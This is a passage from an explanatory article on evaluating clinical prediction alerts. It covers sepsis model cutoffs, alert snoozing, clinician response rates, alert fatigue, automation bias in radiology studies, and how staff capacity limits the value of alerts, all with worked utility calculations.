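The rankings also suggest that the cutoffs were the problem. The models' AUROCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, correlated strongly between hospital C and hospitals A and B (0.94 and 0.95), but their utility scores had almost no correlation (−0.03 and 0.01). Reyna and Clifford combined the models by vote and, for hospital C, required all but one of the selected models to agree before predicting sepsis. This stricter rule did modestly better than the individual models.

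A hospital could therefore run a model silently and set its own cutoff before switching on alerts. This may not be enough if the patients or clinical practices differ in other ways, and Reyna and Clifford acknowledge that perhaps no model trained at A and B could have worked well at C.

### Predictions made after treatment has begun

The challenge often gives the most weight to the hours in which a warning is least useful. The organisers date the onset of sepsis to a worsening of organ function or the clinicians' suspicion of infection, whichever comes first, and they infer suspicion from orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. If suspicion came first, clinicians had already acted by the time the heavily weighted hours after onset began.

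In the Michigan study of the Epic sepsis model, Kamran and colleagues found that in 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A lactate test was the first such order in 47% of cases.

The Epic model's poor performance before those orders has two possible causes. Less information was available then, with a median of 22 orders in the record, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could learn from clinicians' suspicions. To separate the causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that didn't use orders. They looked at predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. Excluding those made after the first sign of treatment lowered the simple model's AUROC by 0.09 and the Epic model's by 0.15. The larger drop suggests that the Epic model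 relied partly on what clinicians had already done, although the lack of early data hurt both models.

Clinicians may also want to act well before the official onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, an hour before the challenge's reward peaks. The challenge's onset time is also based on that definition. However, every case was sepsis, and clinicians on a ward must also decide about many patients who only look septic.

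An evaluator can value an early alert without relying on the official onset by replacing the expected wait in Horvitz and colleagues' formula with the hours gained. The hours gained are how much sooner the alert leads to treatment than usual care would, or zero if usual care is faster. Records from a silent run show when staff acted without the model. Once the model is live, its alerts affect those times, so the evaluator needs a comparison group.

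If staff would have begun treating the patient in the hourly example five hours before onset even without the model, only the positive predictions at hours −13, −8 and −7 could have brought treatment forward. The eight from hour −4 onwards came too late, yet they account for 90% of the model's advantage over one that makes no positive predictions (12.89 of 14.34 points).

### Snoozing

After an alert fires, the system can suppress further alerts for a set time. Handler and colleagues call this snoozing, and score a snoozed prediction as negative because staff do not receive it. In Scenario C, they add a 40-minute snooze to the rules of the cardiac arrest alarm. The model now makes a prediction every ten minutes, and the data contain 13 predictions and two events.

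| Period | Event ahead | Alarms without snoozing | Alarms with snoozing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 20 to 50 | None | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 20 |
| Minutes 80 to 100 | Event 1 | 80, 100 | 80 |
| Minutes 110 to 120 | Event 2 | 110, 120 | 120 |

Without snoozing, the alarm sounds eight times. Two of these are useful, four are false and two are redundant true positives. Snoozing removes five of the six unwanted alarms, and staff still get a warning of both events.

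| | Without snoozing | With snoozing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| U-precision | 2.0 / (2.0 + 4.4) = 0.31 | 2.0 / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.67 |
| U-recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total utility | −2.4 | 1.0 |

Ordinary recall halves because the silenced repeats count as missed events, which makes snoozing look no better than raising the cutoff. Leaving snoozed predictions out of the count would instead hide any event that the system missed entirely during a snooze.

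Handler and colleagues also tried a 24-hour snooze in their experiment with blood pressure readings. It cut unwanted alarms from 23 to 11 and raised u-precision from 0.20 to 0.31. U-recall stayed at 0.50, while ordinary recall fell from 0.47 to 0.29.

Handler and colleagues chose the best cutoff separately for each version, 27.5% without snoozing and 25% with it, so the versions differed in more than snoozing. A lower cutoff would normally produce more alarms, so the comparison may understate the effect of snoozing. The results are also imprecise because each version had only about five useful alarms.

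### Accounting for the delay

Snoozing can also delay a useful alarm. In Scenario C, the snooze that began at minute 80 was still running at minute 110, when the model first predicted event 2. Staff heard no alarm until minute 120, but that alarm still had the full value of 1.

A time-dependent score would reduce the value if staff no longer had enough time to respond:

value of first alarm = lead time / time needed, up to a maximum of 1

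If event 2 happened at minute 125 and staff needed 15 minutes to prepare, the alarm at minute 110 would be worth 1, and the alarm at minute 120 would be worth 5 / 15 = 0.33. With snoozing, u-precision would then be 1.33 / 2.33 = 0.57 instead of 0.67, u-recall would be 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the total would be 0.33 instead of 1.0. That total is still much higher than the −2.4 without snoozing, because these rules penalize false alarms heavily.

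With milder penalties, accounting for the delay can change the decision about whether to snooze alerts. If a false alarm did 0.1 of harm and a redundant one 0.02, the total would be 1.56 without snoozing. With snoozing, it would be 1.90 if the evaluator ignored the delay, but only 1.23 if the evaluator included it.

### Choosing when to suppress alerts

Handler and colleagues recommend testing a range of cutoffs with each snooze length and choosing the best combination. The patient in the hourly example shows why a longer snooze can be worse. Assume each hour of earlier treatment adds 0.1 to utility and each interruption subtracts 0.05. Staff find nothing wrong at hour −13, but would start treatment at once if an alert came at hour −8. Under usual care, they start at hour −5. The model's predictions stay the same throughout.

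| Rule | Alerts | Hours gained | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 11 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 4-hour snooze | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 12-hour snooze | 2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 24-hour snooze | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| No alerts once treatment starts | 2 | 3 | 0.20 |

With a 12-hour snooze, the unhelpful alert at hour −13 blocks the useful one at hour −8, and the next alert comes four hours after treatment has started. The best rule in the table stops the alerts when a treatment order appears in the record, instead of using a timer. This rule would fail if staff ordered antibiotics for a minor infection and the patient then became septic.

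The evaluation in *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* suppressed further alarms for 48 hours after each one, the same length as the model's prediction window. It applied the same rule to a standard early warning score, so the comparison was fair. On a ward, though, a false alarm on Monday morning could suppress a true one on Tuesday night.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that waits before the first alarm instead. It records a warning each time the risk crosses the cutoff and sounds an alarm only after a certain number of warnings within a set period. In the hourly example, requiring two warnings in a row would remove the false start at hour −13 and sound the alarm at hour −7, two hours before usual care. Requiring three warnings within four hours would delay the alarm until hour −2, three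 hours after staff began treatment.

Suppressing alerts can be safer if the score stays visible, because a nurse who opens the patient's record at hour −8 can still see that the risk has risen. The evaluator should then score predictions made while alerts are snoozed as display messages, with a lower probability of response and no penalty for interruption, rather than as negative predictions that nobody saw.

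## How clinicians respond, and how to put the response into the score

In the ward examples so far, staff respond to half of the alerts and a fifth of the display messages, whether the predictions are true or false. Real response rates vary with the clinician, the patient and the alerts that came before. These rates determine what an alert is worth and how high a patient's risk should be before the hospital sends one.

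### From an output to the right action

A true alert helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it, acts on it and takes the right action. The response probability is therefore a product:

a = P(seen) × P(believed if seen) × P(acted on if believed) × P(right action if acted on)

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.8, then a is 0.49, about the value assumed for the ward's alerts. Even if everyone who saw an alert believed it, a would rise only to 0.61. Measuring the steps separately helps a hospital decide what to change. If staff don't see the alerts, a different channel may help, and if they see them but don't believe them, more precise predictions may help.

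The last step does not apply to a false alert, because any test or treatment the alert prompts is unnecessary. The best response is to read the alert and dismiss it.

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. When a patient's vital signs reach the alert threshold there, a nurse has to examine the patient and, if the score is high enough, notify a doctor. The doctor may then review the patient and change the treatment. An evaluator could look for each step in the patient's record. The doctors gave more weight to a nurse's worry than to the score, so the nurse may have to find an alert convincing before it can influence the doctor. Doctors found the scores arbitrary and preferred the probability of a specific event, whereas nurses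 wanted advice on how to respond.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Software marked suspicious scans with an orange alert and moved them to the top of the queue. It also logged how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert, which gave a measure of whether they engaged with the alerts.

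| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement when the software flagged a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the alerts, while the most engaged checked them critically. The agreement rate alone would not distinguish the two groups. Hovering is only a rough sign of attention, since a radiologist can notice an orange alert without moving the cursor over it.

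The agreement rate also overstates how much a model changes clinicians' decisions. Radiologists agreed with 84% of all positive predictions, but they read every scan anyway and would have found many of the clots unaided. If they would have diagnosed a clot in 80 of every 100 flagged scans without the software, the software changed about four diagnoses per 100.

### Overrides and acceptances

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it or not acting on it. Overriding is the right response to a false alert, and it does no harm if staff are already treating the patient. Some patients also have persistently abnormal readings. The clinicians in Brisbane mentioned people whose oxygen level is always low because of chronic lung disease, and people whose blood pressure will stay low for hours while treatment for septic shock takes effect.

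An override can also be a mistake. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial of 54,991 women, radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms before deciding whom to recall. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports recall rates of 14.2% for examinations a radiologist flagged and 4.6% for those the software flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the investigators' concern that radiologists responded too little to the software's correct flags and too much to its incorrect ones. The recall rates cannot confirm or rule this out because they do not show which women had cancer.

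Acceptance is no better as a measure of benefit. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the skull. About half trusted the software when its finding matched their own, but only two of the 65 trusted it when the findings differed. If a clinician accepts only the alerts that confirm an existing opinion, the acceptance rate can be high even though the alerts change nothing. Radiologists may also accept some alerts defensively, since 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software.

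The ward model shows how misleading the override rate can be. Suppose staff at first act on 60% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. They then either become more selective and act on fewer false alerts, or tire and act on fewer true ones. As before, acting on a true case is worth 1, an unnecessary work-up −0.1 and each interruption −0.05.

| | True alerts acted on (of 30) | False alerts acted on (of 120) | Override rate | Total utility |
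|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 18 | 36 | 64% | 6.9 |
| Staff become selective | 18 | 12 | 80% | 9.3 |
| Staff tire | 12 | 36 | 68% | 0.9 |

The override rate is highest when the alerts do the most good. An evaluator therefore needs separate response rates for true and false alerts, and usually has to review a sample of records to get them.

### The risk at which an alert is worth sending

The threshold for sending an alert is the treatment threshold, C / (B + C), corrected for the response probability and the interruption cost. Let p be the patient's risk, B the gain from acting on a true case, C the loss from acting on a non-case and k the cost of the interruption. Staff respond with probability a, but the interruption costs k whether they respond or not, so the expected value of an alert is

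a × [p × B − (1 − p) × C] − k

This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C) + k / (a × (B + C))

The second term is the extra risk needed to make up for the interruption. For the ward, B is 1, C is 0.1 and k is 0.05.

| Response probability | Lowest risk that justifies an alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 55% |

At a response probability of 0.05, the threshold reaches 100%, so even an alert about a patient who is certain to deteriorate would only break even.

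Under the formula, a hospital whose staff ignore most alerts should raise the cutoff, even though lowering it might seem like a way to miss fewer patients. But raising the cutoff only limits the losses, and the hospital may gain more by sending the alerts to someone else or fixing the step at which they fail.

Response rates also differ between people. Some of the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected half of the positive predictions, while others accepted nearly all of them. If everyone shares one cutoff, the evaluator should put the average response probability into the formula rather than averaging the individual thresholds. Suppose half the staff respond to 90% of alerts and half to 10%, with patients divided evenly between them. The average response probability is 0.5, so the right shared cutoff is 18%. Averaging the two groups' thresholds, 14% and 55%, would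 give 34%, which is much too high.

Clinicians who examine the patient or read the chart should respond more often to true alerts than to false ones. If a₁ is the response probability for true alerts and a₀ for false ones, the alert is worth sending when

p > (a₀ × C + k) / (a₁ × B + a₀ × C)

With the ward's initial rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.08 / 0.63, or 13%. An evaluator who knew only that staff acted on 36% of all alerts would calculate a threshold of 22% and a total utility of −1.0. The true total is 6.9, so a hospital relying on the pooled rate would switch off a useful system.

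### When the interruption cost changes

The formula treats k, the harm from an interruption, as a constant, but that harm depends on what the person is doing. Suppose a nurse spends a fifth of the time preparing drugs, when the harm is 0.2, and the rest on tasks where it is 0.0125. The average is 0.05, the figure used for the ward. But with a response probability of 0.5, the threshold is 45% while the nurse is preparing drugs and 11% at other times.

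An alert about a patient at 30% risk should therefore wait until the nurse has finished. Horvitz and colleagues include this option by estimating how long it will be until the person is free. If a deteriorating patient loses 0.1 of utility per hour of delay, a ten-minute wait lowers expected utility by about 0.005 at 30% risk, but it reduces the utility lost to the interruption by 0.1875. The calculation would be very different for a cardiac arrest, where a ten-minute delay could be fatal.

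Few hospital systems track what a nurse is doing at a given moment, but a ward could still use simple rules, such as holding less urgent alerts during scheduled medication rounds.

### The alarm and the clinician as one system

The formulas also assume that *a* stays the same when the cutoff changes. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied what happens when *a* changes with the cutoff, with factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms in mind. They used signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether noisy evidence contains a signal. The observer's performance depends on how well the evidence separates signal from noise and on how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes.

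In Sorkin and Woods's model, an automatic monitor checks a process and sounds an alarm if the evidence passes its cutoff. A human operator then looks at the data, which partly overlap with what the monitor used, and decides whether to act. Designers usually choose the cutoff that gives the monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this cutoff does not give the best performance for the monitor and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can improve their joint performance greatly.

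Responding less often to imprecise alerts can be good judgement, because fewer of them are true. If 20% of alerts are true, a nurse who receives one starts from odds of 1 to 4 that the patient is deteriorating. With B at 1 and C at 0.1, acting is worthwhile at odds of 1 to 10 or higher, so the nurse should act unless the bedside examination lowers the odds by a factor of more than 2.5. If only 5% of alerts are true, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the nurse should act only if the examination nearly doubles them.

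The examination adds less information if the nurse relies on the same vital signs as the model, because the nurse's agreement is then partly based on evidence the model has already used.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). False alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Lowering the cutoff produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it tends to weaken compliance and strengthen reliance.

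According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods found that the monitor and operator together may outperform the operator alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments give some support for tolerating false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. An alert classified 75% of the aircraft correctly in both experiments, but it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft in one and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they judged collisions more accurately and did better at the cursor task.

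However, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a collision course, so even the alert with more false alarms had a precision of 72%. The ward model's precision is 20%, which gives staff far more reason to stop complying. The pilots also gained nothing overall from an alert with an extra "maybe" level, so tiered designs may not help clinicians either. But the "maybe" alerts still interrupted the pilots, with a voice or a light at the edge of the display, whereas the tiered ward system shows middle scores without an interruption.

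### A stricter cutoff on the ward

Suppose the hospital raises the ward model's cutoff so that it sends 80 alerts instead of 150. Of these, 24 are true and 56 are false, so precision rises from 20% to 30% and sensitivity falls from 60% to 48%. Staff notice that the alerts are more often right, and the response probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The total utility becomes

24 × 0.6 × 1 − 80 × 0.05 − 56 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 14.4 − 4.0 − 3.4 = 7.0

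The total was 1.5 with the original cutoff. With the new cutoff, it would have been 12 − 4 − 2.8 = 5.2 if staff had still responded to only half of the alerts. The changed mix of alerts adds 3.7, and the better response adds another 1.8.

With the stricter cutoff, the model misses six more deteriorating patients than with the original, but staff help almost as many, 14.4 on average instead of 15. A calculation that assumes staff always respond and alerts have no downside would give nearly the same result for both cutoffs, 18.0 for the original and 18.4 for the stricter one.

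How far the hospital should go depends on how quickly the response improves. Assume, for illustration, that the response probability always equals precision plus 0.3.

| Alerts | True | False | Response probability | Total if response stays at 0.5 | Total if response improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 120 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 24 | 56 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 18 | 32 | 0.66 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
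| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 6.2 |

If clinicians respond at a fixed rate, sending 80 alerts is best. If they respond more often when precision is higher, sending 50 is slightly better. The 30 extra alerts have a precision of 20%, above the 18% threshold for a response probability of 0.5. Each looks worth sending on its own, but together they make staff less responsive to the other 50.

The value of one more alert therefore needs another term:

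a × [p × B − (1 − p) × C] − k + Δa × G

Δa is the change in response probability that the extra alert causes, usually a small negative number. G is the value the other alerts would have if staff responded to all of them and interruptions did no harm. For the ward's original 150 alerts, G is 30 − 12 = 18. If an extra alert lowers the response probability by 0.001, this lowers the total value by 0.018, more than a third of the harm from the interruption itself.

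An evaluator should count alert fatigue only once. Some committees may set a high penalty for interruptions because they expect this fatigue. If the response probability also falls as alerts increase, the score subtracts the same harm twice.

The size of Δa is hard to establish. Clinicians plausibly respond more as precision rises, but the effect may be weaker or slower than assumed, particularly among staff who learned to ignore an earlier version of the alert.

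### Evidence on alert fatigue

Studies of alert fatigue rarely measure it directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported on alerts to clinicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and that definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

| Measure | Reviews reporting it (of 22) |
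|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 12 |
| Override rate | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 10 |
| Whether overrides were appropriate | 3 |
| Response time | 2 |

Ray and colleagues explain why a high override rate does not prove that clinicians have alert fatigue. In one study, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. If clinicians had been worn out, they would probably have overridden all types of alert at similar rates. They may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were. Showing fewer alerts would not correct that misjudgement and could remove some useful warnings, but describing the danger more clearly might help.

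Ray and colleagues' proposed measure is a statistically significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. They say the proposal still needs testing. On the ward, the evaluator would need to track a₁ and a₀ separately, starting in the first months of use. The evaluator would also need to allow for changes in precision, since staff have good reason to respond less if the alerts become less accurate.

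The evidence on whether more alerts make clinicians less responsive is mixed. Del Gaizo and colleagues cite earlier research linking a high alert burden and repeated alerts to lower responsiveness, while Ray and colleagues refer to studies in which acceptance did not fall steadily as alerts increased. So an evaluator should not assume that each additional alert does the same damage. Alert volume can be very large, as at the bigger of the two Brisbane hospitals, which had about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, or roughly 410 a day.

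In the study of lung scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive predictions in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or may have begun to defer to it too readily. These explanations have opposite implications for utility, because learning raises a₁, while deference also raises a₀.

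Low precision can also damage the reputation of software that performs well by other measures. *ESR Essentials* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that looks for unsuspected clots in the lungs. It flags 94% of patients who have a clot and correctly clears 95% of those who don't. If 3% of patients have a clot, then in 1,000 scans it flags about 28 true cases and 49 false ones, so 63% of the flags are false. Del Gaizo and colleagues use the term "accuracy paradox" for technically accurate software that seems inaccurate to its users because most of its alerts are wrong.

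In their survey, only 18% of the radiologists thought that false positives were rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% thought that the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. About 31% said that frequent false positives made them second-guess their own decisions. An evaluator who counted only the seconds needed to dismiss an alert would miss this burden. Some radiologists complained that the output arrived after they had finished reading the scan. The survey recorded opinions about one product, and radiologists with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

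### Withholding uncertain predictions

A hospital could hide the predictions that are most likely to be wrong instead of raising the cutoff for everyone. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, a prediction model estimated the risk of death or intensive care. At discharge, it estimated the risk of a return visit within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, flagged predictions as likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the simulated clinician did not see those predictions.

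The simulation took the clinicians' original decisions from the records, then applied two rules for changing them:

- Clinicians always accepted a prediction about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint. They accepted 20% of predictions about other patients.
- They changed their decision only if the model predicted that the patient was worse off than they had thought.

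The table compares AUROCs. The last column gives the best of three methods for choosing which predictions to hide.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
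| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped at discharge, where clinicians were better than the model but the simulated acceptance rules made them follow its mistakes. It did harm at triage, where the model was better than clinicians and the auditor hid useful advice. In Boston, clinicians would have made their best discharge decisions without a model.

The results depend on how the simulated clinicians behave. Brown and colleagues found similar patterns when they varied the 20% acceptance rate, but they did not test removing either rule. Under the rules, acceptance does not depend directly on whether the prediction is correct, although real clinicians may recognise some errors. The simulated clinicians also never accept a prediction that a patient is better off than the clinician thought, so the simulation cannot include false reassurance.

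Brown and colleagues acknowledge that users might interpret a missing prediction in ways the simulation does not capture. If users learn that the system hides its weaker predictions, they may trust the visible ones too much. On a ward display, users could also mistake a blank for a low score, so the evaluator should give withheld predictions their own row in the utility table.

### Wrong outputs that clinicians follow

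A high response probability is harmful when the output is wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from real software, but the researchers had chosen the results and deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong.

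The researchers also changed how they presented the AI results. They told the radiologists that the result would be either kept in the patient's file or deleted, and in the last session they drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was abnormal.

| Condition | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
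| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, correct AI results made radiologists more accurate, but after seeing a wrong result they missed more cancers and ordered more unneeded follow-ups. They ordered fewer unneeded follow-ups if they thought the result would be deleted, perhaps because no record would then show that they had disagreed with it. Adding a box to the images that the AI called abnormal reduced missed cancers, even though the images it called normal had no box. The researchers suggest that the box saved effort on the abnormal images, leaving more attention for the rest.

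The study was a small pilot. The analysis included five radiologists, and only four images had a false "normal" result, so each figure for missed cancers is based on about 20 readings. The session without AI always came first and the session with boxes always came last, so practice or familiarity could have affected the comparison. The radiologists also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

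A later mammography study found a similar effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes ten readers who examined cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. When the software missed the cancer, their median sensitivity was 39% with it and 71% without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that 14 of the 60 test cases had false negative results and another 14 had false positives. Readers would normally see far fewer errors, so the study shows how they respond to an error but not how often patients would be harmed.

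Experienced clinicians may be less swayed by false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. After a false positive from the software, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. If the pattern also holds on wards, a₀ could be higher at night, when junior staff may work with less supervision.

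How an output is delivered also affects how people respond to it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants made fewer false alarms when they had to request the computer's marks than when the marks appeared automatically. Incorrect marks increased false alarms either way, so showing marks only on request may reduce these errors without eliminating them.

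### Measuring false reassurance

Studies like these can help an evaluator estimate the false reassurance that the ward example simply assumed. For each false negative on a display, the expected harm is

P(seen) × [P(missed after a low score) − P(missed without the model)] × harm of a miss

In the X-ray study with no boxes and results kept, the difference in brackets is 0.330 − 0.027, or about 0.30. If every clinician on the ward saw the display and reacted the same way, the 20 false negatives would reduce the display's total by about 6, from 3.6 to −2.5. If only a third of them looked at it, the rate would be about 0.10 per false negative, the figure used earlier, and the total would be 1.6.

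Radiologists judging a single image may not be a good model for ward staff, who can talk to the patient and check again an hour later. But the calculation does show that making a display more visible both raises the response to high scores and exposes more people to low scores that are wrong.

### Relying on an alert's silence

Clinicians may also find the absence of an alert reassuring. Nurses soon discover that an alert was false but may never learn that the model missed a patient who deteriorated on the next shift. On the ward, 830 of the 850 patients without an alert stay well, so the model appears to be right about 98% of the time when it gives no alert.

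Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results. This agreement does not prove that they relied on the software, because most patients with a negative result probably had no clot. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only four of 65 radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. But radiologists may be reluctant to admit this or may not notice doing it.

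Reading times give limited evidence of how clinicians respond. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI saved an average of 1.5 seconds per image. The savings occurred only on images that the software classified as negative. Readers may have checked those images less carefully, or they may have needed less time to confirm that nothing was wrong.

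Staff who rely on an alarm that rarely misses anything can give more attention to other patients. Wickens and Colcombe expected pilots to do better at their main task when an alarm missed less, partly because they could give that task more attention. But reliance does harm when staff check less often on a patient whom the model has missed.

Even a little misplaced reliance can change the value of the ward's alerts. Suppose the lack of an alert leads staff to miss one in ten of all false-negative patients, whom they would have caught under usual care. Each of these misses has a harm of 1. The original cutoff has 20 false negatives, so its total falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The stricter cutoff has 26, so its total falls from 7.0 to 4.4. It is still better, because the gain from fewer and more credible alerts outweighs the harm from six more false negatives.

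A hospital can look for this effect by comparing how often staff check patients without alerts before and after the system goes live. If nurses take vital signs less often or doctors visit later, and the patients are otherwise similar, the evaluator should no longer assign a value of zero to the absence of an alert.

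## Staff capacity and follow-through

A nurse may read a correct alert, believe it and still have no time to see the patient. The alert then adds nothing to usual care, and the interruption makes things slightly worse.

Suppose staff have time for 60 extra work-ups among the ward model's 1,000 patients. The model makes 150 positive predictions, 30 of them true. If staff respond to each alert as it comes until their time runs out, they reach about 12 of the 30 deteriorating patients. If they work from a list sorted by score, they can start with the 50 highest-scoring patients, 18 of whom are deteriorating, and then see ten patients with middling scores.

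| Delivery | Deteriorating patients helped | Unnecessary work-ups | Interruptions | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 12 | 48 | 150 | −0.3 |
| Unsorted list | 12 | 48 | 0 | 7.2 |
| List sorted by score | 19.2 | 40.8 | 0 | 15.1 |

The 90 alerts that nobody has time for account for 4.5 of the 7.5 lost to interruptions. The sorted list does best because staff can compare patients before choosing. A nurse who receives alerts one at a time cannot know whether a sicker patient will come later.

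Average capacity can also be misleading, because the number of patients who need care varies from day to day. Suppose a model correctly flags an average of two patients a day, at random, and a nurse can see two a day. About a third of days will bring three or more patients, while on quiet days the nurse will have time to spare. If no patient can wait until the next day, the nurse will miss 27% of the patients flagged. The calculation gets harder when patients can also refuse or go home, so evaluators often simulate many days and count how many patients the nurse sees.

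### Advance care planning at Stanford

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated a workflow that Stanford Hospital was planning. A model would estimate each newly admitted general medicine patient's risk of dying within 12 months. Staff would offer high-risk patients advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient would want if they became too ill to decide.

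To establish who should have this conversation, a palliative care nurse reviewed 191 patients' charts without seeing the model's output and recorded whether each patient's death within a year would be a surprise. The researchers could match 178 of these admissions to length-of-stay data. In 29.2% of the 178, the nurse would not have been surprised, and the researchers counted these patients as appropriate for planning. The model's AUROC against the nurse's judgement was 0.86.

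| Outcome | Planning appropriate? | Planning provided? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Yes | −$28,613 |
| False negative | Yes | No | −$37,085 |
| False positive | No | Yes | −$14,970 |
| True negative | No | No | −$11,646 |

The utilities are negative because they represent healthcare spending. The true positive and false negative figures come from a randomised trial of palliative care consultations in 2002 and 2003. Over the six months after discharge, spending averaged $21,252 per patient with usual care and $14,486 with a consultation, which itself cost $1,911. After adjustment for inflation, the net saving is $8,472. The true negative figure is average annual health spending per person in the United States, and the false positive figure adds $3,324 for the consultation.

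The table therefore mixes annual and six-month spending. This does not affect the choice of cutoff, because the annual figure is in both of the last two rows and only the differences matter. The gain from a conversation with an appropriate patient, B, is $8,472, and the loss from an unnecessary one, C, is $3,324. The threshold probability is

3,324 / (8,472 + 3,324) = 28%

Jung and colleagues tried every cutoff and kept the one with the highest simulated utility, rather than fixing it at 28%. This was sensible because the model predicts death, whereas the nurse judged whether planning was appropriate. A 28% risk of death may not mean a 28% chance that the patient should have the conversation.

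For each of 5,000 simulated days, the simulation drew a daily number of admissions from the hospital's records (the average was 9.4) and picked that many patients at random from the 178. It then sorted them into the four groups and added up their utilities. In the best case, every patient the model flagged had the conversation, and the average utility was −$17,701 per admission. If nobody had the conversation, the average calculated from the four utilities would be about −$19,100, so the best case was worth roughly $1,400 more per admission.

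Jung and colleagues then added limits to see how much of that gain would remain.

| Limit | Setting | Share of best-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or another nonclinical obstacle | 30% of appropriate patients | Just under 75% |
| Daily capacity | 1 patient | Just under 50% |
| Daily capacity | 5 patients | Almost 100% |
| Discharge before completion | Planning takes 1 day on average | 92% |
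| Discharge before completion | Planning takes 2 days on average | About 75% |
| Discharge before completion | Planning takes 4 days on average | 62.5% |
| Combined limits | No outpatient follow-up | About 65% |
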